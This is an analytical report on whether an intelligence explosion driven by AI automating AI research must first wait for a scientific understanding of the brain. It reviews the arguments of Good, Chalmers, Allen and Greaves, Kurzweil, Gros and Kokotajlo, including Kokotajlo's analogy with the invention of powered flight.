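# Does an intelligence explosion have to wait for an understanding of biology?

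## The intelligence explosion argument and where biology could enter it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence that begins when AI systems can do the research that improves AI. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for most of its history it concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. Some critics argue that nobody will know how to build them until neuroscience has explained the brain in detail, which they expect to take many decades. In this report, the "biological requirement" refers to the first of these two claims, that nobody can build AI able to do AI research without first gaining some biological knowledge, usually about the brain.

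The early stages of the loop are now visible inside AI companies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how AI systems that get better and faster at AI research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. They report that the share of approved code that AI systems write at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, but they judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion. They name four frictions that could slow the loop, none of which is a lack of knowledge about the brain: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as long training runs.

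### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He left the next step implicit, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells it out. One AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on, a process researchers now call recursive self-improvement.

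Nothing in the inference concerns living tissue. It starts from what the machine can do and would go through whatever the machine consisted of.

Biology does enter Good's account of how people would build the first ultraintelligent machine. To design it, he wrote, "we need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both". His "or" leaves open that a better understanding of thought, without much anatomy, might be enough. He spent much of the essay on a speculative theory of how groups of brain cells might hold memories and meanings. He expected the first machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, meaning a large number of simple units that loosely imitate brain cells and learn by changing the strength of the connections between them. People would teach it by reward and punishment, much as they teach a child. He declined to guess about later machines because ultraintelligent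 machines would design them, so the brain has a role in his account only in the building of the first one.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers later set the argument out in numbered steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

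1. AI will exist before long (the equivalence premise).
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after (the extension premise).
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after (the amplification premise).

It follows that AI++ will exist before too long. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Ignorance of the brain is not a defeater in this sense, because if people need knowledge they lack to build AI, they do not yet have the capacity to build it. Their ignorance would then be a problem for the equivalence premise itself.

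These premises contain no more biology than Good's inference does. The extension premise assumes that people will probably create AI by a method they can keep improving, as they usually can with a program or a learning algorithm. The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that thesis is false, the gains can shrink with each generation. In his example, a gain of 10% in one generation leads to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If that pattern continued, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started. Biology appears only among Chalmers's reasons for believing the equivalence premise. One is the possibility of emulating a brain. Another is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some,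 ought to be able to do it faster.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Someone could therefore believe that AI must wait until we understand the brain, and that this will take another hundred years, without contradicting him. Such a wait would be a problem for forecasts that an explosion will happen soon, and most of the dispute is about those forecasts.

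The threshold is also lower than the phrase "human-level AI" suggests. Chalmers points out that the series could start with a system well below human level overall, provided that it could improve itself or design better systems. He also restates the argument without relying on a general notion of intelligence, using a single capacity that helps produce systems with more of that capacity. Programming ability is one candidate. An intelligence explosion therefore has to wait for an understanding of biology only if the particular abilities used in AI research require it. A machine might have those abilities while lacking much of what a brain does.

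Many objections to the argument have nothing to do with biology. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) sorts earlier critics into those who doubt that general intelligence is a coherent idea and those who deny that machines will reach human level soon, then adds his own objection that the argument's growth assumptions are too ambitious. The claim that AI requires an understanding of biology is a reason for the second group's view. Much of the recent technical work concerns growth instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for instance, presents models in which no explosion follows if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. In Chan and colleagues' terms, progress after full automation speeds up if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and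 1.9 for three subfields of AI, with wide uncertainty. An opponent could accept these estimates and still hold that full automation has to wait for neuroscience.

The biological requirement can be confused with a more radical position. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, attribute to the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn the view that intelligence can arise only from biological evolution, so that a non-biological intelligence is impossible. If that is right, learning more about the brain will not help anyone build one. The biological requirement is only that an understanding of biology has to come first, and it allows that AI will be possible once we have that understanding.

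### What there is to know about a brain

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out a brief electrical pulse when those signals add up to enough. It receives most of its signals on dendrites, the branching fibres that spread from the cell body. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses can grow stronger or weaker, and neuroscientists regard this as one of the main ways brains learn. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and it plays a large part in perception, planning and language. Good estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with some twenty to eighty dendrites and thousands of synapses. Later counts of the neurons are higher.

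"Understanding the brain" can mean at least two things, and much of the dispute depends on which one a speaker means. Implementation-level understanding is knowing how cells, synapses and molecules physically carry out a computation. Algorithm-level understanding is knowing what a circuit computes and by what procedure, well enough to write a program that does the same.

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, argues that a neural circuit's function can be simple even when its mechanism is not. His example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of thirty-odd neurons in lobsters and their relatives that produces the rhythm driving the stomach muscles. A programmer can produce a steady rhythm with a single line of code. Biologists have mapped the ganglion's wiring, and have recorded from its cells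 and modelled it on computers for decades, but they still cannot fully explain how the rhythm arises from the parts. The same neuron can behave quite differently in different animals, and a single cell's composition changes over time. Byrnes takes the example from *The Idea of the Brain*, a history of neuroscience, and says he has not checked the book's references.

Such a program might add one to a counter at every tick of a clock, send out a pulse when the counter reaches ten, and reset it to zero. It contains no ion channels or neurotransmitters. A biologist could not use it to predict how warm water or a drug would change the lobster's rhythm, because those effects depend on the cells, but it would be enough for an engineer who only wanted the pulse.

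### Four routes to a first AI researcher

Chalmers lists several ways people might arrive at AI or at something more intelligent than themselves. Hutter (2012) gives a similar list in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, and most of the items on it are software. For the question of biology, the possibilities fall into four groups.

Engineering from scratch covers writing an intelligent program by hand, training one by machine learning, and breeding one by artificial evolution, in which a computer varies a population of programs and keeps the best. In principle, this route needs no new knowledge of biology, though engineers may borrow from biology. It can still be hard. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected that devising the software would involve many false starts even after hardware had matched the brain. In 2010, Chalmers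 thought that the missing piece was the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close to finding them.

Brain-inspired AI copies the brain's algorithms in outline, without copying its cells. Its designers need to understand the algorithms of whichever circuits do the useful work, but not how the cells carry them out. How much of the brain this includes is debatable. A designer who wants a machine that reasons and learns may not need the circuits that regulate breathing.

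Whole brain emulation runs a particular brain on a computer. It needs a detailed scan of that brain and enough implementation-level understanding to model how its cells behave. Algorithm-level understanding is optional in principle, because a faithful enough copy would work even if no one could explain why. In 1965, Good speculated that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, but he doubted that anyone would fund it. Chalmers adds that making an emulation more exact does not make it more intelligent, so this route would lead to an explosion only indirectly. For example, emulated people might run on faster hardware and do the research that finds a better method.

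The last route is to enhance human researchers. Drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants might make them intelligent enough to build the AI that nobody can build now. This route requires knowing which interventions in a living brain raise intelligence without doing serious harm. An enhanced person is not an AI system, unless one follows Chalmers in counting people with implants as partly artificial. Chalmers suspects that enhancement would be at best a first stage, because brain tissue is slow and non-biological systems would overtake it. Hutter doubts that drugs and genetic engineering could produce an explosion by themselves.

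An intelligence explosion needs only one of the routes to work. Emulation may depend on cellular detail that nobody will have for a century, but this delays an intelligence explosion only if every other route is closed too. Anyone who argues that biology is required therefore has to show that engineering from scratch, without help from the study of brains, will fail or will stall before AI can do AI research.

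### Necessity and speed

The critics' case depends on two claims. The first is that AI able to do AI research requires biological knowledge that people do not yet have. The second is that this knowledge will come slowly. Biology rules out an intelligence explosion soon only if both are true. If the knowledge is necessary but arrives within ten years, the explosion has to wait for it at most ten years. If engineers never need the knowledge, the explosion does not have to wait for it, even if understanding the brain takes three centuries.

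Both claims also depend on how much knowledge they refer to. It is more plausible that AI needs a few more general principles from the brain than that it needs a full account of every synapse. But the principles might be found next year, while the full account could well take centuries. A critic therefore has to show that the same knowledge is both necessary for AI and slow to come, and cannot use the few principles to argue for necessity and the full account to argue for slowness.

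Most proponents of an intelligence explosion deny that it has to wait for an understanding of biology. Byrnes is a clear case, because he agrees that explaining everything the human brain does, down to the implementation, sounds like a project of centuries, yet he expects brain-inspired AI within perhaps a few decades. He thinks it needs only the brain's algorithms, though he admits that his forecast rests on a gut feeling. Good had conceded a little to the opposing view with his remark about the brain or thought or both, but he still expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

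The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil mainly denies that understanding the brain will be slow. In his 2005 book he predicted human-level AI by 2030, and Chalmers lists that date among the forecasts based on estimates of when people will be able to emulate an entire brain. Kurzweil bases his optimism on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As Fisher and Severini summarise it, any single technology grows fast and then levels off, but a successor with steeper growth takes over each time, so progress as a whole stays exponential. If brain science follows the same curve, a task that looks like a century's work at today's pace may take a few decades. Chalmers's impression in 2010 was that most neuroscientists thought such dates too optimistic. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves agreed, and in 2011 they argued against Kurzweil that an intelligence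 explosion requires an understanding of the brain and that this understanding will come slowly.

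## The argument that AI must wait for brain science

Allen and Greaves answered Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, with an article in the October 2011 *MIT Technology Review* titled *The Singularity Isn't Near*. By "singularity" they meant a tipping point at which ever smarter machines surpass all human capabilities, which Kurzweil expected around 2045. Allen and Greaves thought it might happen one day but would be "a very long time coming" because people would first have to understand human cognition.

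Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month, and bloggers took sides. One post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), set passages from the two articles side by side. Its author thought Allen was more realistic about the difficulties but credited Kurzweil for his optimism and his record of solving earlier problems.

### The argument in steps

Allen and Greaves began with Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. They pointed out that it is an assertion that past rates of progress predict future ones, not a law of physics, so it could stop holding. They added that such forecasts are exponential largely because they assume a constant supply of more powerful computers. But a faster computer only runs today's programs faster. A singularity would also require smarter programs, and they thought nobody could write those without a scientific understanding of how human cognition works.

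AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive, later broke the case into steps. Slightly condensed, the version in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) runs as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs better software as well as better hardware.
2. People could get that software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent to a brain from scratch.
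3. They are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045. Neuroscientists have only scraped the surface of cognition, and their progress is irregular and does not seem to be accelerating exponentially.
4. They are unlikely to duplicate a brain by 2045. Even with good scans they would need to know how the scanned parts behave, and they know little about that.
5. They are unlikely to build an equivalent from scratch by 2045. AI research is far from doing so and does not seem to be improving fast enough.

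Human-level AI will therefore not arrive by 2045.

The conclusion follows if all the steps are true and step 2 lists every route. Step 2 leaves out one that Chalmers considered, the enhancement of human researchers. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* treats this as the route that matters, and says people will need "a much smarter breed of human" before they can see their way to a singularity. The omission probably does little to weaken a forecast about 2045, because anyone born with enhanced intelligence after 2011 would have had barely three decades to grow up and do the work.

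A more serious difficulty is that the steps are weaker than what Allen and Greaves wrote. Step 2 makes brain science one option among three. Allen and Greaves said that nobody can create the software that could set off a singularity without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition", so even people building from scratch would need that understanding first. Only this stronger claim is the biological requirement. If brain science is just one option, the argument depends on step 5, which is about the state of AI research in 2011 and could be false even if everything Allen and Greaves believed about neurons were true.

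Part of their reason for the stronger claim was that AI programs were brittle. A program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in other games, and a medical program with immense knowledge of the human body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. These examples were fair in 2011, although ordinary chatbots now make inferences like the second one. The examples showed that AI lacked something, but not that the missing thing had to come from studying brains.

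A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* thought Allen focused too much on replicating human intelligence as a precondition for a singularity. The phrase "equivalent to a brain" in step 2 has the same fault, because an intelligence explosion needs only a machine that can do AI research.

Allen and Greaves also changed what people have to understand. They said it was necessary to understand the foundations of human cognition, but when they argued that this was far off, they talked about "every facet of the human brain" and how much neurons vary. We can't infer much about when the foundations will be known from evidence that the full account is far off.

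### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves expected slow progress mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. They wrote that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they typically need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it, and have to keep expanding their theories in more complex ways.

They offered several kinds of evidence that this happens in neuroscience. In a passage highlighted by The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more neural variation they find, so understanding its structure gets harder as they learn more. They also pointed to imaging. According to the summary in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, each time better imaging has let scientists see more of the brain, they have found new intricacies that confused them.

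Allen and Greaves also appealed to the history of science. They wrote that in complex fields such as neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research, slow laboratory work alternates with unpredictable insights, and occasionally a new paradigm makes scientists reconsider what they thought was settled. AI Impacts lists three of the discoveries behind this claim: long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a synapse after heavy use), the arrangement of cells in the cortex into columns, and neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to reorganise itself).

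The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because if breakthroughs are unpredictable, they can come early as well as late. That is a reason to distrust both Kurzweil's date and a confident forecast that nothing will happen before 2045.

The evidence about variation and imaging is better, and it suggests that each further detail takes more research to discover than the last. But progress as a whole may not slow down, because research capacity can grow too. Suppose each new layer of detail about the brain takes twice as much research as the one before. If the amount of research done each year stays constant and the first layer takes ten years, the second takes twenty and the third forty. But if research capacity, including instruments and software as well as people, doubles every decade, scientists finish one layer per decade for as long as the doubling continues. If capacity doubles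 every five years, they eventually finish one every five years. The complexity brake describes only how much research each layer takes, so we can't tell from it alone whether neuroscience will slow down.

Life expectancy may be an example of the steady case. In *Emotional control*, the theoretical physicist Claudius Gros (2011) notes that it has risen in a nearly straight line for two centuries, even though medical research has grown very rapidly. He presents this as diminishing returns, which it may well be, but life expectancy has still kept rising. The analogy is loose, since people live longer for many reasons besides medical research.

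Steady progress could still be too slow for Kurzweil's timetable, which Allen and Greaves said needed a "massive acceleration" in brain science. Whether it did depends on how much remains to be learned, since a field can be near its goal even as it slows down. The complexity brake argument does not include an estimate of how much remains.

In AI Impacts' reconstruction, the complexity brake applies to AI research as well as biology, which is one of the reasons for step 5. This helps Allen and Greaves rule out building AI from scratch, but it makes the brake a version of the economists' worry that ideas become harder to find. The estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues cite suggest that in AI the gains from more research have so far outweighed this difficulty, though the estimates don't cover neuroscience. If they are too high, the brake would weaken the intelligence explosion even after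 machines had taken over the research, however much anyone knew about the brain.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, began by complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book whose title he had adapted, since he cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil had written the book partly to answer critics who said that software was stagnating while hardware improved quickly, or that the brain was too complicated. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the book's answers were right.

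Kurzweil then defended the law of accelerating returns. He agreed that it is not a physical law, but said that most scientific laws describe what emerges from many smaller events. Nobody can predict where a given gas particle will go, yet the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. He argued that individual technology projects are likewise unpredictable, while the overall trend in price-performance and capacity follows a remarkably predictable path.

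The comparison shows that unpredictable parts can produce a predictable whole, but not that technology is such a case. A gas contains an enormous number of particles that all obey the same physics, whereas a technology trend is the work of far fewer people, who change their plans when money or ideas run out. Even if the trend is reliable, price-performance and capacity measure computing power, and Allen and Greaves had said that the bottleneck was software and the understanding behind it.

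The gas example is relevant to the complexity brake, however. Someone who studied a gas more and more closely would keep finding detail in the paths of its particles, but would need none of it to calculate the pressure. If brains are like this, researchers could keep finding more variation among neurons without the brain's algorithms turning out to be any more complicated. The example can't show whether brains are like this, and the question remains open.

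Allen objected that such laws work until they don't. Kurzweil replied that Allen had confused a particular technology with the longer trend. In the 1950s engineers improved computers by making vacuum tubes smaller. That eventually stopped working, but as it neared its limit, researchers came under pressure to find a replacement. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* argues that this amounts to saying all future problems will be solved because past ones were, though it concedes that this may be unfair to Kurzweil. The criticism has some merit in the case of the brain, because chipmakers replacing vacuum tubes knew they wanted a smaller, faster switch, while neuroscientists looking for the principles of cognition don't have such a clear specification.

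Allen and Greaves had also said that every structure and neural circuit in the brain is unique. Kurzweil called this impossible, because the genome is too small to hold a separate design for each circuit. He concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns many times, with perhaps a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms in the cortex alone. He granted that experience adds a lot of information, but pointed out that it does the same for AI systems. If he is right about the repetition, scientists have far fewer designs to work out than there are circuits, and most of the variation they see under the microscope may come from growth and learning.

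Finally, Kurzweil said that Allen and Greaves had mischaracterised his proposal as a bottom-up simulation of the whole brain, made without understanding how the brain processes information. He was describing brain-inspired AI, in which scientists would understand in detail how each type of neuron works, find out how the brain's modules connect, and use the resulting methods to guide the design of intelligent systems. He thought these methods could speed up work in AI, much of which had progressed without significant insight into the brain.

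Kurzweil gave brain science a large part in his own plan but did not make it a precondition for all AI. If the knowledge comes late, AI developers would lose a source of help, which is a smaller problem than the one Allen and Greaves had in mind. Innovation Toronto reported that in a later book, *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil attributed Allen's objections to "scientist's pessimism". He said that scientists struggling with the next set of problems cannot take seriously a description of technology ten generations ahead. That may be true, but people who forecast that far ahead may also overlook problems that the scientists can see.

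AI Impacts judged that Allen's article did not contain enough support to decide the matter. The controversial claims are that neuroscience and AI are both moving too slowly to arrive by 2045, and others with at least as much expertise disagree with them. Settling the question would require comparable measures of how far each field has come and how fast it is moving. Allen described progress only qualitatively, and knowing that a field is slow and has far to go isn't enough to work out whether it will reach a particular point by a particular date. Kurzweil's numbers do not fill this gap either, to the extent that they measure computers. We can use a doubling in computing power to calculate how much faster a simulation would run, but not what fraction of the brain's algorithms anyone has worked out.

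### Copying a brain without understanding it

In another reply, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the blogger Lincoln Cannon (2011) argued that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand, provided they can scan them. He wrote that brain scanning was improving exponentially and that, if the trend continued, people would be able to simulate human brains this century. If thinking depends on the brain's pattern and not its material, a detailed enough copy would think, even if nobody understood how it worked.

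Allen and Greaves had anticipated something like this when they discussed duplication. A scan shows where the parts are, but a simulation also has to reproduce what they do. In a comparison quoted by Big Think, they said that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight. Cannon agreed that function was essential, but saw no reason why scanners should improve only in spatial detail and not also in recording change over time. He gave functional magnetic resonance imaging as an example. It is a poor example because the technique tracks changes in blood oxygen, and each point in its images averages over a very large number of neurons, so it can't show what individual cells are doing.

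Cannon is right that whole brain emulation does not need algorithm-level understanding. But copying a brain requires more knowledge of cells than explaining thought would, because people can turn a scan into a working model only if they know how a neuron or synapse of a given appearance behaves. This is implementation-level understanding, which people lack according to AI Impacts' fourth step.

Cannon's timetable also conflicts less with Allen and Greaves's position than his tone suggests. "Sometime this century" could mean 2090, and they denied only that the singularity would come by about 2045. Cannon said he did not know whether a singularity would ever happen. He was mainly disputing the inference from "we will not understand brains for a long time" to "we will not have machines that match them for a long time". His argument against that inference works if we come to understand cells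 sooner than we understand thought.

### Whether a mind can understand itself

If no mind can understand a system as complex as itself, neuroscientists face a bigger obstacle than the complexity brake, because they could work forever without fully understanding the human brain.

Gros starts from the working hypothesis that higher intelligence needs a more complex brain or program. If so, the complexity an intelligence can handle might always fall short of the complexity of its own architecture, a possibility he calls the complexity conundrum. He speculates that this may partly explain why neuroscientists have had such trouble finding the brain's overall working principles, and why engineers still knew almost nothing about the architecture for human-level AI after half a century of research. He himself calls the question "handwaving".

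Even if the principle holds for one person, scientists work together. Discover's *Can we grasp the brain's complexity* quotes a neuroscience paper that raises the same riddle and suggests that where one brain fails, a large and "diversely-skilled army of brains" may come closer. Researchers divide a problem into parts, write down what they find, and use instruments and computers to keep track of more than anyone could remember. Teams of engineers build modern airliners even though no single engineer knows every component. The riddle would still matter if understanding the brain meant holding all of it in one head at once, but an engineer can write a program without doing that, as long as the parts that different people understand fit together.

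The conundrum also equates the complexity of a system with the complexity of the principles behind it. Elsewhere in the same paper, Gros suggests that a few hundred working principles might be enough for a basic understanding of the human brain, with the rest of its complexity arising as the brain organises itself. If that estimate is anywhere near right, the principles would fill a textbook, and an algorithm-level understanding of the brain could be within reach even if the brain is far too complicated for anyone to picture neuron by neuron.

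Gros did not think the conundrum would prevent human-level AI, because people could fall back on trial and error, using evolutionary algorithms, or on brute-force reverse engineering if that proved feasible. But he thought it would rule out the singularity, because each new intelligence would presumably be as unable to understand its own design as people are to understand theirs. This doesn't seem to follow. If people can produce a machine as intelligent as themselves by trial and error, without understanding it, that machine could produce a better one the same way. His argument also requires that blind search become hopelessly slow as minds become more complex. It might, but he doesn't estimate how quickly the search would slow down.

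### Disagreements among proponents

Views on whether an intelligence explosion requires an understanding of biology do not divide neatly between its proponents and sceptics. Cannon defended copying brains without understanding them. Six days later, Kurzweil replied to Allen that this was not his proposal. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* agrees with Allen that the brain is poorly understood, but insists that nobody should consider the problem impossible.

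Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wanted to make the case for an intelligence explosion, stated a form of this requirement in a paper they were writing together. Muehlhauser posted part of it to LessWrong in December 2011 as *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (lukeprog, 2011). They wrote that AI "will require progress" in several grand scientific projects, including reverse-engineering the brain. A reader called lessdazed replied "Maybe it won't," objecting that nobody could know this, and suggested attributing the claim to experts instead. The claim is also hard to reconcile with their statement in the same draft that nobody knows what it takes to build AI other than by emulation, or what groundwork that would need.

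Lessdazed's second objection is more useful for forecasting. The draft called whole brain emulation more predictable than other kinds of AI because it might mostly need better versions of existing technology. He replied that this makes only the latest likely date more predictable. If extrapolating from existing methods gives a working emulation in, say, 2080, then AI should exist by about then, but someone might find a quicker method sooner. He added that people might build an AI before they understood general intelligence, without being able to follow how it worked. On this view, an estimate of how long brain science will take sets an upper limit on the wait for AI, and it would also set a lower limit only if AI required an understanding of the brain.

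Two people who both took advanced AI seriously had the most direct clash on LessWrong in 2015. One had applied for a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on AI risk. He compared what scientists know about the brain to the physics of someone who has discovered that spraying water on a sunny day makes a rainbow. "It's not even physics yet," he wrote. The other thought that scientists already understood some areas fairly well, and that understanding the brain was overrated anyway. He gave only a 1% chance that an intelligence explosion would need it.

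They then argued about vision. The first writer granted that neuroscientists understand V1, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, but said this was because V1 keeps a map of the retina with very little processing. By V4, a few stages later, scientists were "completely lost". He counted between 100 and 500 areas in the brain, and said a simplified model fitted two of them well and another ten to twenty-five moderately well. His opponent accepted all this but asked why it mattered, arguing that engineers evidently did not need an explanation of V4, because software was approaching the visual ability of mammals without one.

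This is a good reply as far as vision goes, and the first writer more or less conceded it. He said he was confident that people could write software to classify images, music and faces, but he doubted that they could combine such abilities into a coherent being with a sense of self, goals and an identity that could reason about morality. His claim had narrowed to a suspicion that some abilities would be out of reach without an understanding of the brain. An AI that does AI research would certainly have to combine many skills and pursue a goal over a long project, but it is much less clear that it would need an identity or a conscience.

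## Whether a machine must work the way a brain does

In the LessWrong exchange about vision, one writer kept naming things about the brain that nobody understood, and the other kept asking why engineers needed to understand them. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later gave a general argument for the second writer's position in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He claims that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about how hard powerful AI will be to build, because evolution would have produced a complicated brain even if a simple design could do the same work.

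### Why evolution would build a complicated brain anyway

Kokotajlo argues that human brains would look no different even if powerful AI needed only a simple artificial neural network, ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long. A brain ten times larger would burn ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth even harder, so natural selection favours intricate modules that provide the same ability with less tissue. A childhood ten times longer would leave more time to be killed by a predator or an accident, so selection favours instincts over learning.

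Intricate designs also require little extra from evolution, since selection already acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations. Much of the brain's complexity may have nothing to do with ability. An animal that learned everything from scratch might be very capable and still leave no offspring, so many instincts may exist to steer animals towards reproduction.

Engineers don't face these pressures. They can build a machine that fills a warehouse and pay for the electricity.

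"Almost no evidence" is a strong claim, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose someone thinks powerful AI is as likely to need elaborate brain-like machinery as not. If it does, the brain is certain to be complicated. If it does not, Kokotajlo's reasons suggest that the brain would still be complicated with, say, 95% probability. Learning that the brain is complicated should then lower the probability of the simple route from 50% to about 49%. Someone who doubts his reasons and replaces the 95% with 50% should drop to 33%, which is a real change but hardly decisive. In both cases, the argument removes a reason for pessimism without making AI any more likely to be easy.

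### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo uses powered flight as a precedent. In the late nineteenth century, a sceptic could have listed many things nobody understood about birds, such as how they soared for miles without flapping or kept their balance in gusts. An optimist could have replied that the key variable was engine power relative to weight, and that someone would build a flying machine within a few years of engines matching bird muscle. Kokotajlo thinks the optimist would have been right.

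Kokotajlo started with a hunch that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable for powered flight. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected power and weight figures for historical engines, mostly from before 1910, and plotted them by date. The ratio rose over time, and powered flight arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, although insight and experiment determined who invented it.

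The data are rough. Nanjajjar could not find power or weight figures for many of the engines he heard about. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, perhaps half of which is not engine, so they make steam look worse than it was. The figure for birds comes from one species, but Kokotajlo says the graph would look much the same if the average bird's muscles were twice or half as powerful for their weight.

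That is plausible, because engines were improving by much more than a factor of two. The engineer Octave Chanute gave independent figures when he introduced Wilbur Wright's lecture, published as *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901). Chanute said that the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier, and that by 1901 some weighed 10. He added that engineers who looked into flight had soon decided that the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor.

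Wright thought this obstacle was mostly gone. He divided the difficulties of flight into wings, power, and balancing and steering, and considered the first two largely solved. Years earlier, an 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground and reached 30 to 40 miles per hour, but it failed because nobody could balance and steer it. He considered every difficulty besides control minor.

According to Google Arts & Culture, the engine in Samuel Langley's aircraft weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower and had the best power-to-weight ratio in the world until 1906. Langley's last attempt at flight failed on 8 December 1903. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew with an engine that must have been heavier for its power. Langley had enlarged his small unpiloted models, and *Langley Aerodrome A*, which reproduces text from the National Air and Space Museum, calls this a grave error because the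 models' aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a full-sized machine.

Kokotajlo argues that extra engine power makes it easier to find a flying machine design that works, so inventors need fewer insights. He does not claim that a strong engine can make any design work, and says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times more powerful. His example was a crude craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity, but he later conceded that a low centre of gravity would not stabilise it. The mistake is awkward because Wright thought stability was the part of the problem that nobody had solved.

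His claim about the decade still holds, because the Wrights solved the control problem within a few years of taking it up. But the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal and the Wrights worked on control with gliders, which have no engine, so people could in principle have started much earlier, though few did. Chanute said that engineers had until recently avoided the subject, and that lighter engines had greatly changed the outlook. Better engines may therefore have brought flight closer partly by persuading capable people that the problem was worth their time. In that case engine power would still predict the date of the first flight, but the precedent would give less support to the idea that matters for AI, that raw power can replace insight.

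### What the Wrights learned from birds

Flight can also be used to argue that AI needs biology. Kokotajlo had heard from a friend, who had read a book on the subject, that the Wrights succeeded because they studied birds and experimented a great deal. If so, engineers began by studying nature before they outdid it at flight.

The 1901 lecture gives this reading some support. After Lilienthal died in 1896, Wilbur went back to a book on animal movement that he had already read several times, then moved on to recent work on flight. But he did not think watching birds would help anyone much. He compared it to learning to ride a difficult horse by watching it from a fence, which is safer than mounting it but produces fewer good riders. He thought progress had been slow because nobody had enough practice. He estimated that Lilienthal had spent about five hours in the air over five years.

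The Wrights balanced their gliders from side to side by twisting the wings so that one end met the air at a steeper angle than the other. They are often said to have got this idea from birds. Even if they did, they borrowed a principle they could state in a sentence, and they did not need to know how feathers work or how a bird senses a gust. Kokotajlo quotes a history of flapping-wing aircraft that calls a comprehensive theory of flapping an "outstanding problem" still, more than a century after the first aeroplane.

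The precedent of flight therefore counts against the claim that engineers must fully understand a natural system before they can match it. It is compatible with the weaker claim that AI developers need a few principles from the brain. But they might find those principles quickly, as engineers did with flight, and then the search would not delay an intelligence explosion by much.

### How much one case can prove

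Kokotajlo calls the flight precedent weak evidence. He would like someone to study many cases in which people designed a machine with an obvious biological counterpart, and says that if flight turned out to be typical, this would be strong evidence that powerful AI could come soon.

Kokotajlo is right to be cautious, because the graph contains many engines but only one invention of the aeroplane. Aerodynamic tables and glider designs improved over the same years as engines did, and we can't tell from a single date how much each contributed. He made his guess before he had the data, which makes it less likely that he picked a variable just because it fit. But he already knew when the aeroplane was invented, so his guess was not a forecast of the kind he wants to make about AI.

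There is also a physical reason why power-to-weight matters for flight. An engine has to push its own weight through the air fast enough for the wings to hold it up. For AI, Kokotajlo treats the size of a neural network and the length of its training as the key variables, and suggests that powerful AI may follow soon after the network matches a human brain in size and its training matches a human lifetime in length. He acknowledges that he has not argued for this choice of variables. It is also hard to determine how much computing a brain does.

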